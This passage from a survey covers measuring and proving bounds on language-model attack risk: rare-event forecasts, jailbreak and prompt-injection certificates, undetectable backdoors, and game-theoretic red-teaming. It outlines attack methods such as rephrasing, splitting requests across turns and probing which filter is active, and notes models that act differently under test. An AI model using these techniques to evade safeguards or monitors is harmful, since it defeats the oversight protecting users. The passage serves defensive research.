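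*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the forecasts at 10,000 tries on two small Qwen models. The share of unbroken requests did not follow a fixed power law because α rose steadily with the number of tries, so a forecast that holds α constant will tend to overestimate how many requests survive. Beyond the first 100 tries, the Beta method's estimates of the surviving share were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, compared with 1.2 for Biroli's own model. The test set had 400 requests. Once all but the hardest had broken, the curve reflected only that request, so the data contained no information about harder ones. The absolute rates are also doubtful, since a human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge.

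### Forecasting the worst query

Feng and colleagues predicted what happens when an attacker makes more attempts at the same requests. A developer also needs to know what happens when users send far more queries than the test contained. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produces no failures, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the evaluator can learn from those probabilities.

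The researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they chose a specific harmful sentence and directly calculated how likely the tested model was to produce it. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies, but it misses replies that give the same information in different words.

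They then used extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel shape. They converted each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the tail is Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

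For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability expected among 100 queries is 10^−6, and the highest expected among 1,000 is 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. On the straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Expected worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
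| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 |

The researchers compared this tail fit with a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through the scores of all the test queries. Ordinary queries dominate a log-normal fit, so it can match most of the data and still be badly wrong about the extremes. Jones and colleagues reported their average errors on a logarithmic scale. As factors, they are roughly:

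| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The tail fit is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. The errors for the worst query were under two percentage points because the probabilities themselves were tiny. The tail fit came within a factor of ten of the true worst query 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of 50. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal fit, which is an advantage in a safety test, where underestimating risk is the worse error.

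In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing that information were off by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether this probability would exceed one half.

The longest forecasts covered a few hundred to a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale, and ten points are few for extrapolating that far. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and the attackers in the experiments did not adapt.

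### Measuring very small probabilities

A forecast of this kind needs a good estimate of each query's elicitation probability. Sampling is too slow to provide one when failures are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, 500 samples will contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get around this. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original was to give it. For example, if the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, about 100 of 500 samples will be harmful. If each of those is 10,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original is 0.01 failures in 500 samples, or one in 50,000.

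The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. To check it, the researchers drew 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is enough to confirm a probability of one in a thousand but not one in a million. For some requests they report estimates far below one in a million, including one of five in a trillion, and nobody has verified those. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives occasionally but the altered copy almost never gives. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside evaluators usually can't use it.

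The most worrying result is that an accurate failure rate for one wording of a request does little to predict the rate for another wording that asks for the same thing. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it better at eliciting harmful answers. With one of the new wordings, the probability that the Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19%.

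Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request on both sides. Because Angell and colleagues used the observed shares instead of a fitted tail, the formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest risk among the test queries, however many new queries there are.

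Newer estimators try to estimate smaller probabilities or work without the altered copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the budget to unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and proposes a better way to score such estimates.

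Nazeri and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind give estimates without guarantees. They instead search for harmful replies to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because the search may miss harmful replies but every one it finds counts toward that probability. This lower bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

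### When attackers change the distribution

Extreme value forecasts estimate the failure probability of the worst of n queries drawn from D. They are easy to confuse with worst-case claims because both concern a worst query, but worst-case risk is the failure probability of the worst attack in the attack set A. As n grows, the failure probability of the worst draw approaches the highest among the attacks that D can produce. If D gives no probability to the most dangerous attack in A, no number of draws will find it.

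The difference matters even when D includes that attack. In the example with three kinds of attack, the third makes up 0.1% of attempts and succeeds 40% of the time. A random test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none of the third kind. In that case, the ten highest failure probabilities in the test will all be 1%, and a line fitted to them will contain no information about the third kind's 40% success rate.

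An attacker who searches can also find attacks that random draws would practically never produce. She learns from each failed attempt what to change, so a few hundred attempts may lead her to a prompt that would appear once in a trillion draws from D. A forecast for a billion random queries would be almost no help in estimating her chance of success.

D may also change because of the defence. Suppose a developer measures the risk under D, finds the most dangerous queries and trains the model to refuse them. A new test on D will show an improvement, which is probably real for ordinary users because they will keep asking much the same things. But attackers will switch to methods that still work. Testing PIGuard on more of the static attacks it blocked, for example, would not have revealed that adaptive attacks could beat it. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also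 invalidate the forecast, even if the queries stayed the same.

Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the forecast to live traffic after release, which would let a developer notice when D changes. But the new data arrive only after attackers have begun using the new method, which may be too late if a single success causes irreversible harm. Forecasts are more useful to her as warnings. If she has a sound forecast that the next million queries will probably include one that succeeds half the time, and those queries all belong to A, she has good reason to think the worst-case risk is at least 50%.

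## When can a worst-case bound be proved?

A certificate is a proved upper bound b on worst-case risk, meaning that r(a) is at most b for every attack a in A. Researchers can prove such bounds for some AI systems, but usually for a much smaller set of attacks than the one people worry about. Proof methods differ in which attacks they cover and in what they assume about the real system.

### Randomised smoothing

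The best-known method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, defended against this with a smoothed classifier. This classifier adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel in many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

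The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is small compared with the cloud's spread, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. So if the model labels nearly every point in the old cloud "cat", it must also label most points in the new one "cat".

To find the exact distance, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from a given move. It is one whose boundary between "cat" and "not cat" is flat and at right angles to the move. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the share of votes for "cat" before the move, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. After a move of length δ, this classifier's share of votes for "cat" is

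Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

Every other classifier keeps at least this share. "Cat" stays in the majority while the share is above one half, so with two possible answers the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With more answers, it is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower limit on the top answer's share and p_B an upper limit on any other's.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and an evaluator runs the classifier on 3,000 noisy copies, and it labels them all "cat". By the rule of three, p is at least 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, so R is about 1.55. If an attacker makes a change of length 1, "cat" still gets at least 86% of the votes. Such a change could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

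Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. But the rule of three is better justified here than in a test of user requests, because the evaluator generates the noise herself, so her samples are independent and come from exactly the distribution in the theorem.

The theorem holds for any underlying classifier and covers every change shorter than R, including those by an attacker who knows everything about the system. It is also tight, which means that nobody could prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. But the radius is often small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. These percentages are averages over images, so the guarantee is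 worst-case over small changes to one photograph but average-case over which photograph the attacker starts from.

### Certificates for language-model filters

An attacker who wants forbidden advice from a chatbot doesn't need to keep the change small or hidden, so certificates for text are usually stated in terms of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker may add or alter. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The system runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions must be the original request, so the system catches the attack if the filter would have caught that request on its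 own.

The system therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the filter catches plain ones. An evaluator can measure the filter's rate on plain prompts without running any attacks. That rate was 92% when Llama 2 served as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts for a small classifier trained for the task. As with smoothing, the guarantee covers every added ending of up to 20 tokens, but the 92% is an average over a list of harmful requests. The guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who picks a request from the other 8%.

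The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that arrives with 100 tokens, the filter has to run this many times:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 6 tokens, scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

Checking for six scattered tokens took the small classifier 28 seconds per prompt, even on the shorter prompts that Kumar and colleagues used. Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to block a harmless request.

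A more basic problem is that many attacks do not consist of a recognisable request plus some extra tokens. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on jailbreaks written in fluent prose, where the harmful content is in the meaning of the whole text. Erasing more tokens made no difference to the attack success rate, because no shortened version was a plain harmful request. The theorem does not cover such prompts, so this result does not refute it, but a developer who advertises "92% certified" is giving no guarantee against one of the most common kinds of jailbreak.

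Pratap and colleagues found a similar problem with SmoothLLM, which makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote among the replies. Its certificate holds only if changing some number k of characters always breaks the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability. This assumption is more believable, but if someone estimates the probability from known attacks, the bound may not hold for a new attack.

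Newer certificates give better bounds for much the same attack sets. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies against small changes that keep a text's meaning, such as synonym swaps. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that votes on random selections of a prompt's tokens. If an attacker controls 5 tokens out of 100, a random selection of 10 contains none of them 58% of the time, compared with 3% for a selection of 50. Smaller selections therefore allow stronger certificates, but they give the classifier less of the text, so it makes more mistakes.

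### Long conversations and poisoned training data

A bound for a single message weakens quickly over a conversation. If a model stays safe with probability at least 95% in each turn, whatever the attacker does, multiplying gives a bound of 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gets better figures by assuming that a conversation well within the safe range tends to stay there. The theorem needs this to hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, but the experiments estimated it by sampling, so the resulting number is only partly proved. The main experiments also allowed only five character edits to a reference message, which excludes gradual persuasion, an attack that works well against real chatbots. When the researchers tried such persuasion, the models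 stayed safe more often than the bound, but that test result adds nothing to the proof.

Certificates can also cover attackers who tamper with training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a method that splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among them. One corrupted example can affect only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models predict the same next word and 20 predict the runner-up, an attacker must corrupt at least 25 examples to overturn the result, because each changed vote narrows the lead of 50 by at most two.

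Ghitu and Wicker extended this to whole phrases and to the tool calls of AI agents, with certificates that hold when an attacker has changed up to 0.5% of the data. They distinguish between guaranteeing that the output will not change at all and guaranteeing that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful phrase. The second guarantee is often more useful because most changes of wording are harmless, but someone has to list the harmful phrases first. Running all the models for each answer is also slow.

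### A certificate for an agent

The filter certificates restrict what the attacker may write. A designer can instead let the attacker write anything and restrict what the agent may do after reading it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves the strongest guarantee of this sort so far, with a machine-checked proof of about 31,600 lines.

The theorem concerns agents that commit to a plan before reading anything untrusted, the kind of system that Nasr and colleagues left out of their adaptive tests. Suppose Alice asks such an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, then opens the email, which contains an instruction to send the number to the attacker's website. A separate program, the monitor, must approve every use of a tool, and it withdraws the agent's web access as soon as the agent opens the email. The language model may well follow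 the instruction, but the request fails and the attacker receives nothing.

Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can use it to tell apart only those secrets that he could also tell apart using the reference agent. This definition permits disclosures the user intended. If Alice lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker who injects an instruction to send it learns nothing he couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting.

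The main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use and never gives those tools back. The theorem holds for any plan and any malicious text. Withdrawing the tools even one step later leaves a gap in which the model can act.

The theorem also places conditions on the model. Each injected instruction must cause a single tool call, and when the model obeys must not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Dongol also lists seven conditions that the surrounding software must meet. For example, the model must have no way to reach a tool except through the monitor, which rules out an unmonitored browser. The attacker must also be unable to write to any source the agent trusts, which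 rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, with no fixed plan.

The definition of security has gaps too. Suppose an agent normally lets a stranger guess a PIN once and says whether the guess was right, but an injection makes it send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so the basic definition counts the agent as secure. Dongol also gives a stricter version that does not let the reference agent's inputs depend on the secret. A monitor that refuses everything is secure by either definition, so a developer has to measure usefulness separately. For example, if Alice wants the agent to reply to the email after reading it, withdrawing the sending tool makes that impossible.

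Another recent proposal, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026), has not yet been tested against a fully adaptive attacker using a live model. A correct theorem doesn't need such a test for the attacks it covers, but the software does, because it may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Proving one answer at a time

One can require a model to prove each answer correct, rather than prove that the model is always right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a simple, trusted program called the verifier. The model is the prover. It gives an answer, and the verifier may query it before accepting or rejecting the answer.

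A small model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by supplying the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have passed the check, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6, and 3 is not.

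The verifier's guarantee is called soundness. For every input, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error, which is zero here. The model's guarantee covers only inputs drawn from a stated distribution. On such inputs, the verifier accepts the model's answer and proof with probability at least β. In a test on 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000, the best version gave the right answer 98.6% of the time and proved it 96% of the time.

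So the same system supports both a worst-case claim and an expected-case claim. The 96% may fall if users start asking about different numbers, and a malicious developer could replace the model with one built to deceive, but neither change would make the verifier accept a wrong answer. A potential safety failure becomes a refusal, which is much more tolerable in most uses, though not when someone needs an answer immediately.

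In other proof systems, s is positive but can be very small. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes six families of tasks for AI agents in which the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. An argument's guarantee covers a smaller attack set and typically depends on some problem being hard to solve.

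All this requires a precise definition of a right answer and a program that can check it. We have such a definition for divisors but not for "this advice is harmless". A person could act as the verifier, but the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people make mistakes while checking.

### Undetectable backdoors

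*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows why an evaluator may not be able to rely on testing. A dishonest developer could build a classifier that behaves normally but lets anyone with a secret key change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. If secure digital signatures exist, an efficient tester who can only query the classifier cannot distinguish it from one without the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who can read every number inside the model, if a well-studied problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve. For such a backdoor, q, the probability that a search finds an existing weakness, is practically zero however long the red team can feasibly search.

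Certificates that assume nothing about the model hold even if it has a backdoor. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to a backdoored classifier, so once the evaluator has smoothed the classifier and certified an answer, no trigger with a norm below R can change that answer. Soundness also holds when the prover has a backdoor. An evaluator who does not trust the developer therefore has a reason to prefer these proofs to any amount of testing.

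The backdoor theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time attacker can forge signatures or solve the lattice problem. An attack on one signature scheme would not refute it, because a backdoor could use another scheme. If signatures turned out to be insecure in general, the theorem would lose its support, and evaluators might be able to detect such backdoors. Smoothing, Dongol's theorem and interactive proofs need no hardness assumption.

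### From a formal property to harm

A proof about a model's internal numbers can be correct and still hard to connect to anything a user would experience. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three filters to detect toxic text. For each filter, they drew boxes around the numbers that its last layer receives for 10,000 toxic examples. They calculated that none of the filters would flag every point inside its boxes.

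However, a point in the box need not correspond to any prompt someone could type, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failures back into text. A pass would have been just as hard to interpret. For the largest model, a single box built from most of the examples contained only 23% of the toxic examples held back for testing, so a filter could flag everything in the box and still miss most toxic text.

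This gap is central to the debate over guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that the developer of a high-stakes system should supply a model of the system's environment, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. For software that controls an insulin pump, the model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would set the permitted range of blood sugar levels. The proof would cover situations that no tester had thought of. Checking the proof could also be far easier than finding it, so developers could use an untrusted AI to find it.

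Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof gives certainty only about symbols. If a patient with an infection responds to insulin in a way the model leaves out, the proof remains valid but the patient is still in danger. Nobody has a model of biology or human society detailed enough to prove that a piece of advice will not help someone do harm. I don't think the proposal answers this objection for general-purpose chatbots, because a better prover does not produce a better model of the world.

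Yao (2025) raises a different objection in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. This is a weak argument against certificates because it concerns a method that must work for every system, while a developer can choose a design that is easy to verify, as Dongol does by fixing the plan in advance. Also, coNP-completeness does not by itself imply exponential running time.

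But some specifications are impossible to meet, so no verifier can prove that a system meets them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gives public advice to an attacker and a defender with directly opposed interests, without knowing who is asking. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least her computing ability can always work out his. The advice is responsible for this only if the attacker could not have found his strategy alone, which requires certain widely believed but unproved separations between classes of problems. In this model, there can be no proof that a chatbot gives defenders all the help they need and attackers less than they need.

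The case for proof is strongest when the harm is an event that software can recognise, such as a secret leaving through a monitored channel or a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. A developer can then build the system so that a theorem covers every attack in a realistic class, and AI systems that write long computer-checked proofs are reducing the effort this takes. When the harm depends on what a text means or what a reader does with it, today's certificates cover too few attacks to support a claim that a chatbot is safe.

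## What does a game-theoretic model of red-teaming guarantee?

A developer who cannot prove a bound for any single defence can sometimes lower her worst-case risk by combining several. Suppose she can afford to run only one of two filters on each request, and attackers have two methods. Her red team has measured how often each filter fails:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
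| Filter X | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Filter Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| X with probability 0.375, otherwise Y | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If she always runs X, attackers will use attack 2 and succeed 60% of the time. If she always runs Y, they will use attack 1 and succeed 50% of the time. But she can also pick a filter at random for each request, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If she runs X with probability p, the attacks succeed with these probabilities:

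- attack 1: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p)
- attack 2: 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)

Raising p makes attack 1 less likely to succeed and attack 2 more likely to succeed, so the worst-case success probability is lowest where the two attacks are equally likely to succeed, at p = 0.375. Either attack then succeeds 35% of the time.

The attacker can guarantee himself the same 35%. If he uses each attack half the time, X and Y both fail 35% of the time, so it makes no difference which one she runs. Any other mix would let her do better. If 80% of his attempts used attack 1, for example, X would fail only 20% of the time. An even split is therefore the least favourable prior over the two attacks.

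This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is always the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game of this kind with finitely many options, the lowest failure rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest one the attacker can guarantee:

min over defence mixes (max over attacks of the failure probability) = max over attack mixes (min over defences of the failure probability)

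This is the minimax theorem, and the number on both sides is the minimax value. The theorem needs mixed strategies. Without them, the developer can guarantee no better than 50%, and the attacker can guarantee only 20%. The theorem also connects worst-case and expected-case safety claims, because the minimax value, a worst-case figure, equals the expected risk of the best defence under the least favourable prior.

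The 35% cap holds even if the attacker knows the figure 0.375, but it fails if he can see which filter the random draw has picked. He would then use attack 2 against X and attack 1 against Y and succeed about 54% of the time, so the developer would have done better to run Y alone. He could learn which filter is on by sending a few test messages each morning if she draws only once a day. A fresh draw for every request prevents this, though the cap still applies only to a single attempt.

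The cap also depends on the accuracy of the measurements in the table. If the red team missed a version of attack 2 that beats Y 40% of the time, that version will succeed against the mix 47.5% of the time.

### Committing before the attacker moves

Since the 35% figure already assumes that the attacker knows the mix, the developer could publish the mix without changing the figure. In games that are not zero-sum, publishing can even help the developer, because a visible chance of getting caught may deter an attacker. This situation can be modeled as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has too few guards to protect every target. She commits to a probability of protecting each one, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. Each player has two payoffs for each target, one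 if it is protected when attacked and one if it is not.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to decide where AI evaluators should spend their time. The targets would be areas of use such as medicine, law and coding, and the guards would be human experts or weaker AI models that red-team the system in their assigned area. US agencies have used the same method to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and for the air marshals and the Coast Guard. Kim and colleagues put the savings at more than $100 million.

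Suppose a developer has one review team, which can review either medicine or coding but not both, and catches every flaw in the area it reviews. A flaw that slips through does 9 units of harm in medicine and 3 in coding, and an attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. If the team always reviews medicine, the attacker targets coding and does 3 units of harm. If the team reviews medicine with probability 0.75 and coding otherwise, the expected harm is 2.25 units whichever area the attacker picks.

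AI evaluators don't yet have the numbers for such a calculation. An airport has a known list of terminals, whereas many AI tasks combine several skills and don't divide neatly into targets. Kim and colleagues say that researchers still need payoffs that reflect rare, severe failures instead of average error, and prior probabilities for the ways a system can fail. Researchers also lack a common way to describe the different mistakes that people, AI reviewers and automated tests make, and have little data on how attackers behave.

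These gaps can undo the benefit. If the review team in the example catches only half the flaws, the same schedule allows about 5.6 units of harm, while always reviewing medicine would allow 4.5. The assumption that the attacker sees the schedule is easier to defend. Kim and colleagues, in a related proposal for auditing training data, call it conservative because outsiders can often learn part of an auditing policy.

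### Training the attacker and the defender together

A table with two filters and two attacks is easy to solve, but someone attacking a language model can send any text. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minimax theorem still applies if a conversation has a fixed number of turns and each message comes from a finite list. But the table would be too large for anyone to fill in. Researchers instead train models to attack and defend, and hope that they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the defender's strategy in a Nash equilibrium is a minimax strategy.

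*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang et al., 2023) calls its version the Red Teaming Game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays against itself. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) returns to separate models, arguing that one model cannot easily learn two opposite goals.

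| | Red Teaming Game | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | A group of attacking models and a group of defending models, over three rounds of dialogue | One model in both roles, for one exchange | One attacking and one defending model; the defender sees the prompt, then replies |
| Payoffs | Zero-sum toxicity score from a model trained on human judgements | Zero-sum score from a judge model, for harmful replies and wrong refusals, plus smaller terms for format and for keeping the request's intent | Much the same, with a different judge model |
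| Equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Nash | Subgame perfect |
| Theorem | Training approaches an approximate equilibrium | At equilibrium, replies to all prompts are safe | At equilibrium, replies to all prompts are safe |

In the Red Teaming Game, each iteration trains a new attacker against the current mix of defenders and a new defender against the current mix of attackers. It then recalculates the best mix for each group, much as in the two-filter example. The convergence proof requires, among other things, that a bonus for varied attacks gradually shrink to zero. The proof establishes where training ends up, but not how safe the defender is at that point.

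The Self-RedTeam theorem is that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The judge scores an unsafe reply −1 and any safe reply, including a refusal, at least 0. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could hold the defender's score to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the equilibrium attacker, which must do at least as well, also holds it to −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it was not playing its best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

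This argument assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. A model that varies its replies could score 0.5 on its good answers, give an unsafe answer 20% of the time, and still average 0.2. Wen and colleagues object that a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only on average, and they use a subgame perfect equilibrium instead. In that equilibrium, the defender gives a best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. If every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, the defender never gives an unsafe one.

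That conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, since a defender that always gives a highest-scoring reply will not give one that scores below a refusal. Getting a model to that point is harder, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee that training will converge to an equilibrium.

Both safety theorems also allow a defender that is useless because it refuses every request. La Malfa and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal in a game about safety alone. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC avoid this by including harmless prompts and penalising the defender for refusing them. La Malfa and colleagues would instead consider only defenders that never fail, and choose the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

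Such a defender may need a long memory. Attackers can split a harmful request into messages that each look harmless, so the same message may be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful request in another. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the latest message cannot both prevent every failure and answer such a message when it is innocent.

### What the trained models achieved

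Ma and colleagues trained small models with about 3 billion parameters. The opening prompts came from a fixed set, and their success rate fell from 52% to 1%. In later rounds of dialogue, the attacking model wrote its own prompts, and about 10% of attacks still succeeded at the approximate equilibrium.

The teams behind Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and reported these attack success rates before and after training:

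| Test | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, fixed jailbreak prompts | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, fixed jailbreak prompts | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 19.8% |
| X-Teaming, adaptive attack over several turns | 88% → 80% | 94.9% → 85.4% |

Both methods helped, but much less against the adaptive attack, X-Teaming. Neither team had trained the model on multi-turn conversations, so the games they analysed don't cover that attack. The safety theorems do cover every single-turn prompt, including those in WildJailbreak, so even one unsafe reply to such a prompt shows that the trained model is not at the equilibrium.

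It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the game. On a larger Qwen model, Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with similar training on a fixed set of attacks. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time with the game and 50.5% without it. Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker, and attacks on it succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. But that defender was also less useful, answering only 49.6% of harmless prompts worded to look suspicious, while MAGIC answered 96.8%.

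### How far from equilibrium?

Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium. It is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best strategy while the other's strategy stayed the same, and it is zero only at equilibrium. Suppose that in the two-filter game the developer runs each filter half the time and the attacker uses each attack half the time. The failure rate is 35%. The attacker could raise it to 40% by always using attack 2, and the developer could not lower it by changing the mix of filters, so exploitability is 5 percentage points. In a zero-sum game, the defender's worst-case risk exceeds the minimax value by at most the exploitability.

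Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to each player. With language models, researchers can only train an opponent and measure its gain. If training misses a better attack, the estimate will be too low, just as a red team's best result can understate worst-case risk. In 2022, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* applied an approximate version of the measure to strategies for protecting computer networks. In the Red Teaming Game, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. These figures are in units of the toxicity score, so 0.8 is not a failure rate.

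Stable results are not enough to show that training has reached an equilibrium. According to *DACE* (2026), attackers tend to settle on a few high-scoring methods while defenders lose resistance to earlier ones. The success rate may then level off because the attacker has stopped finding new methods.

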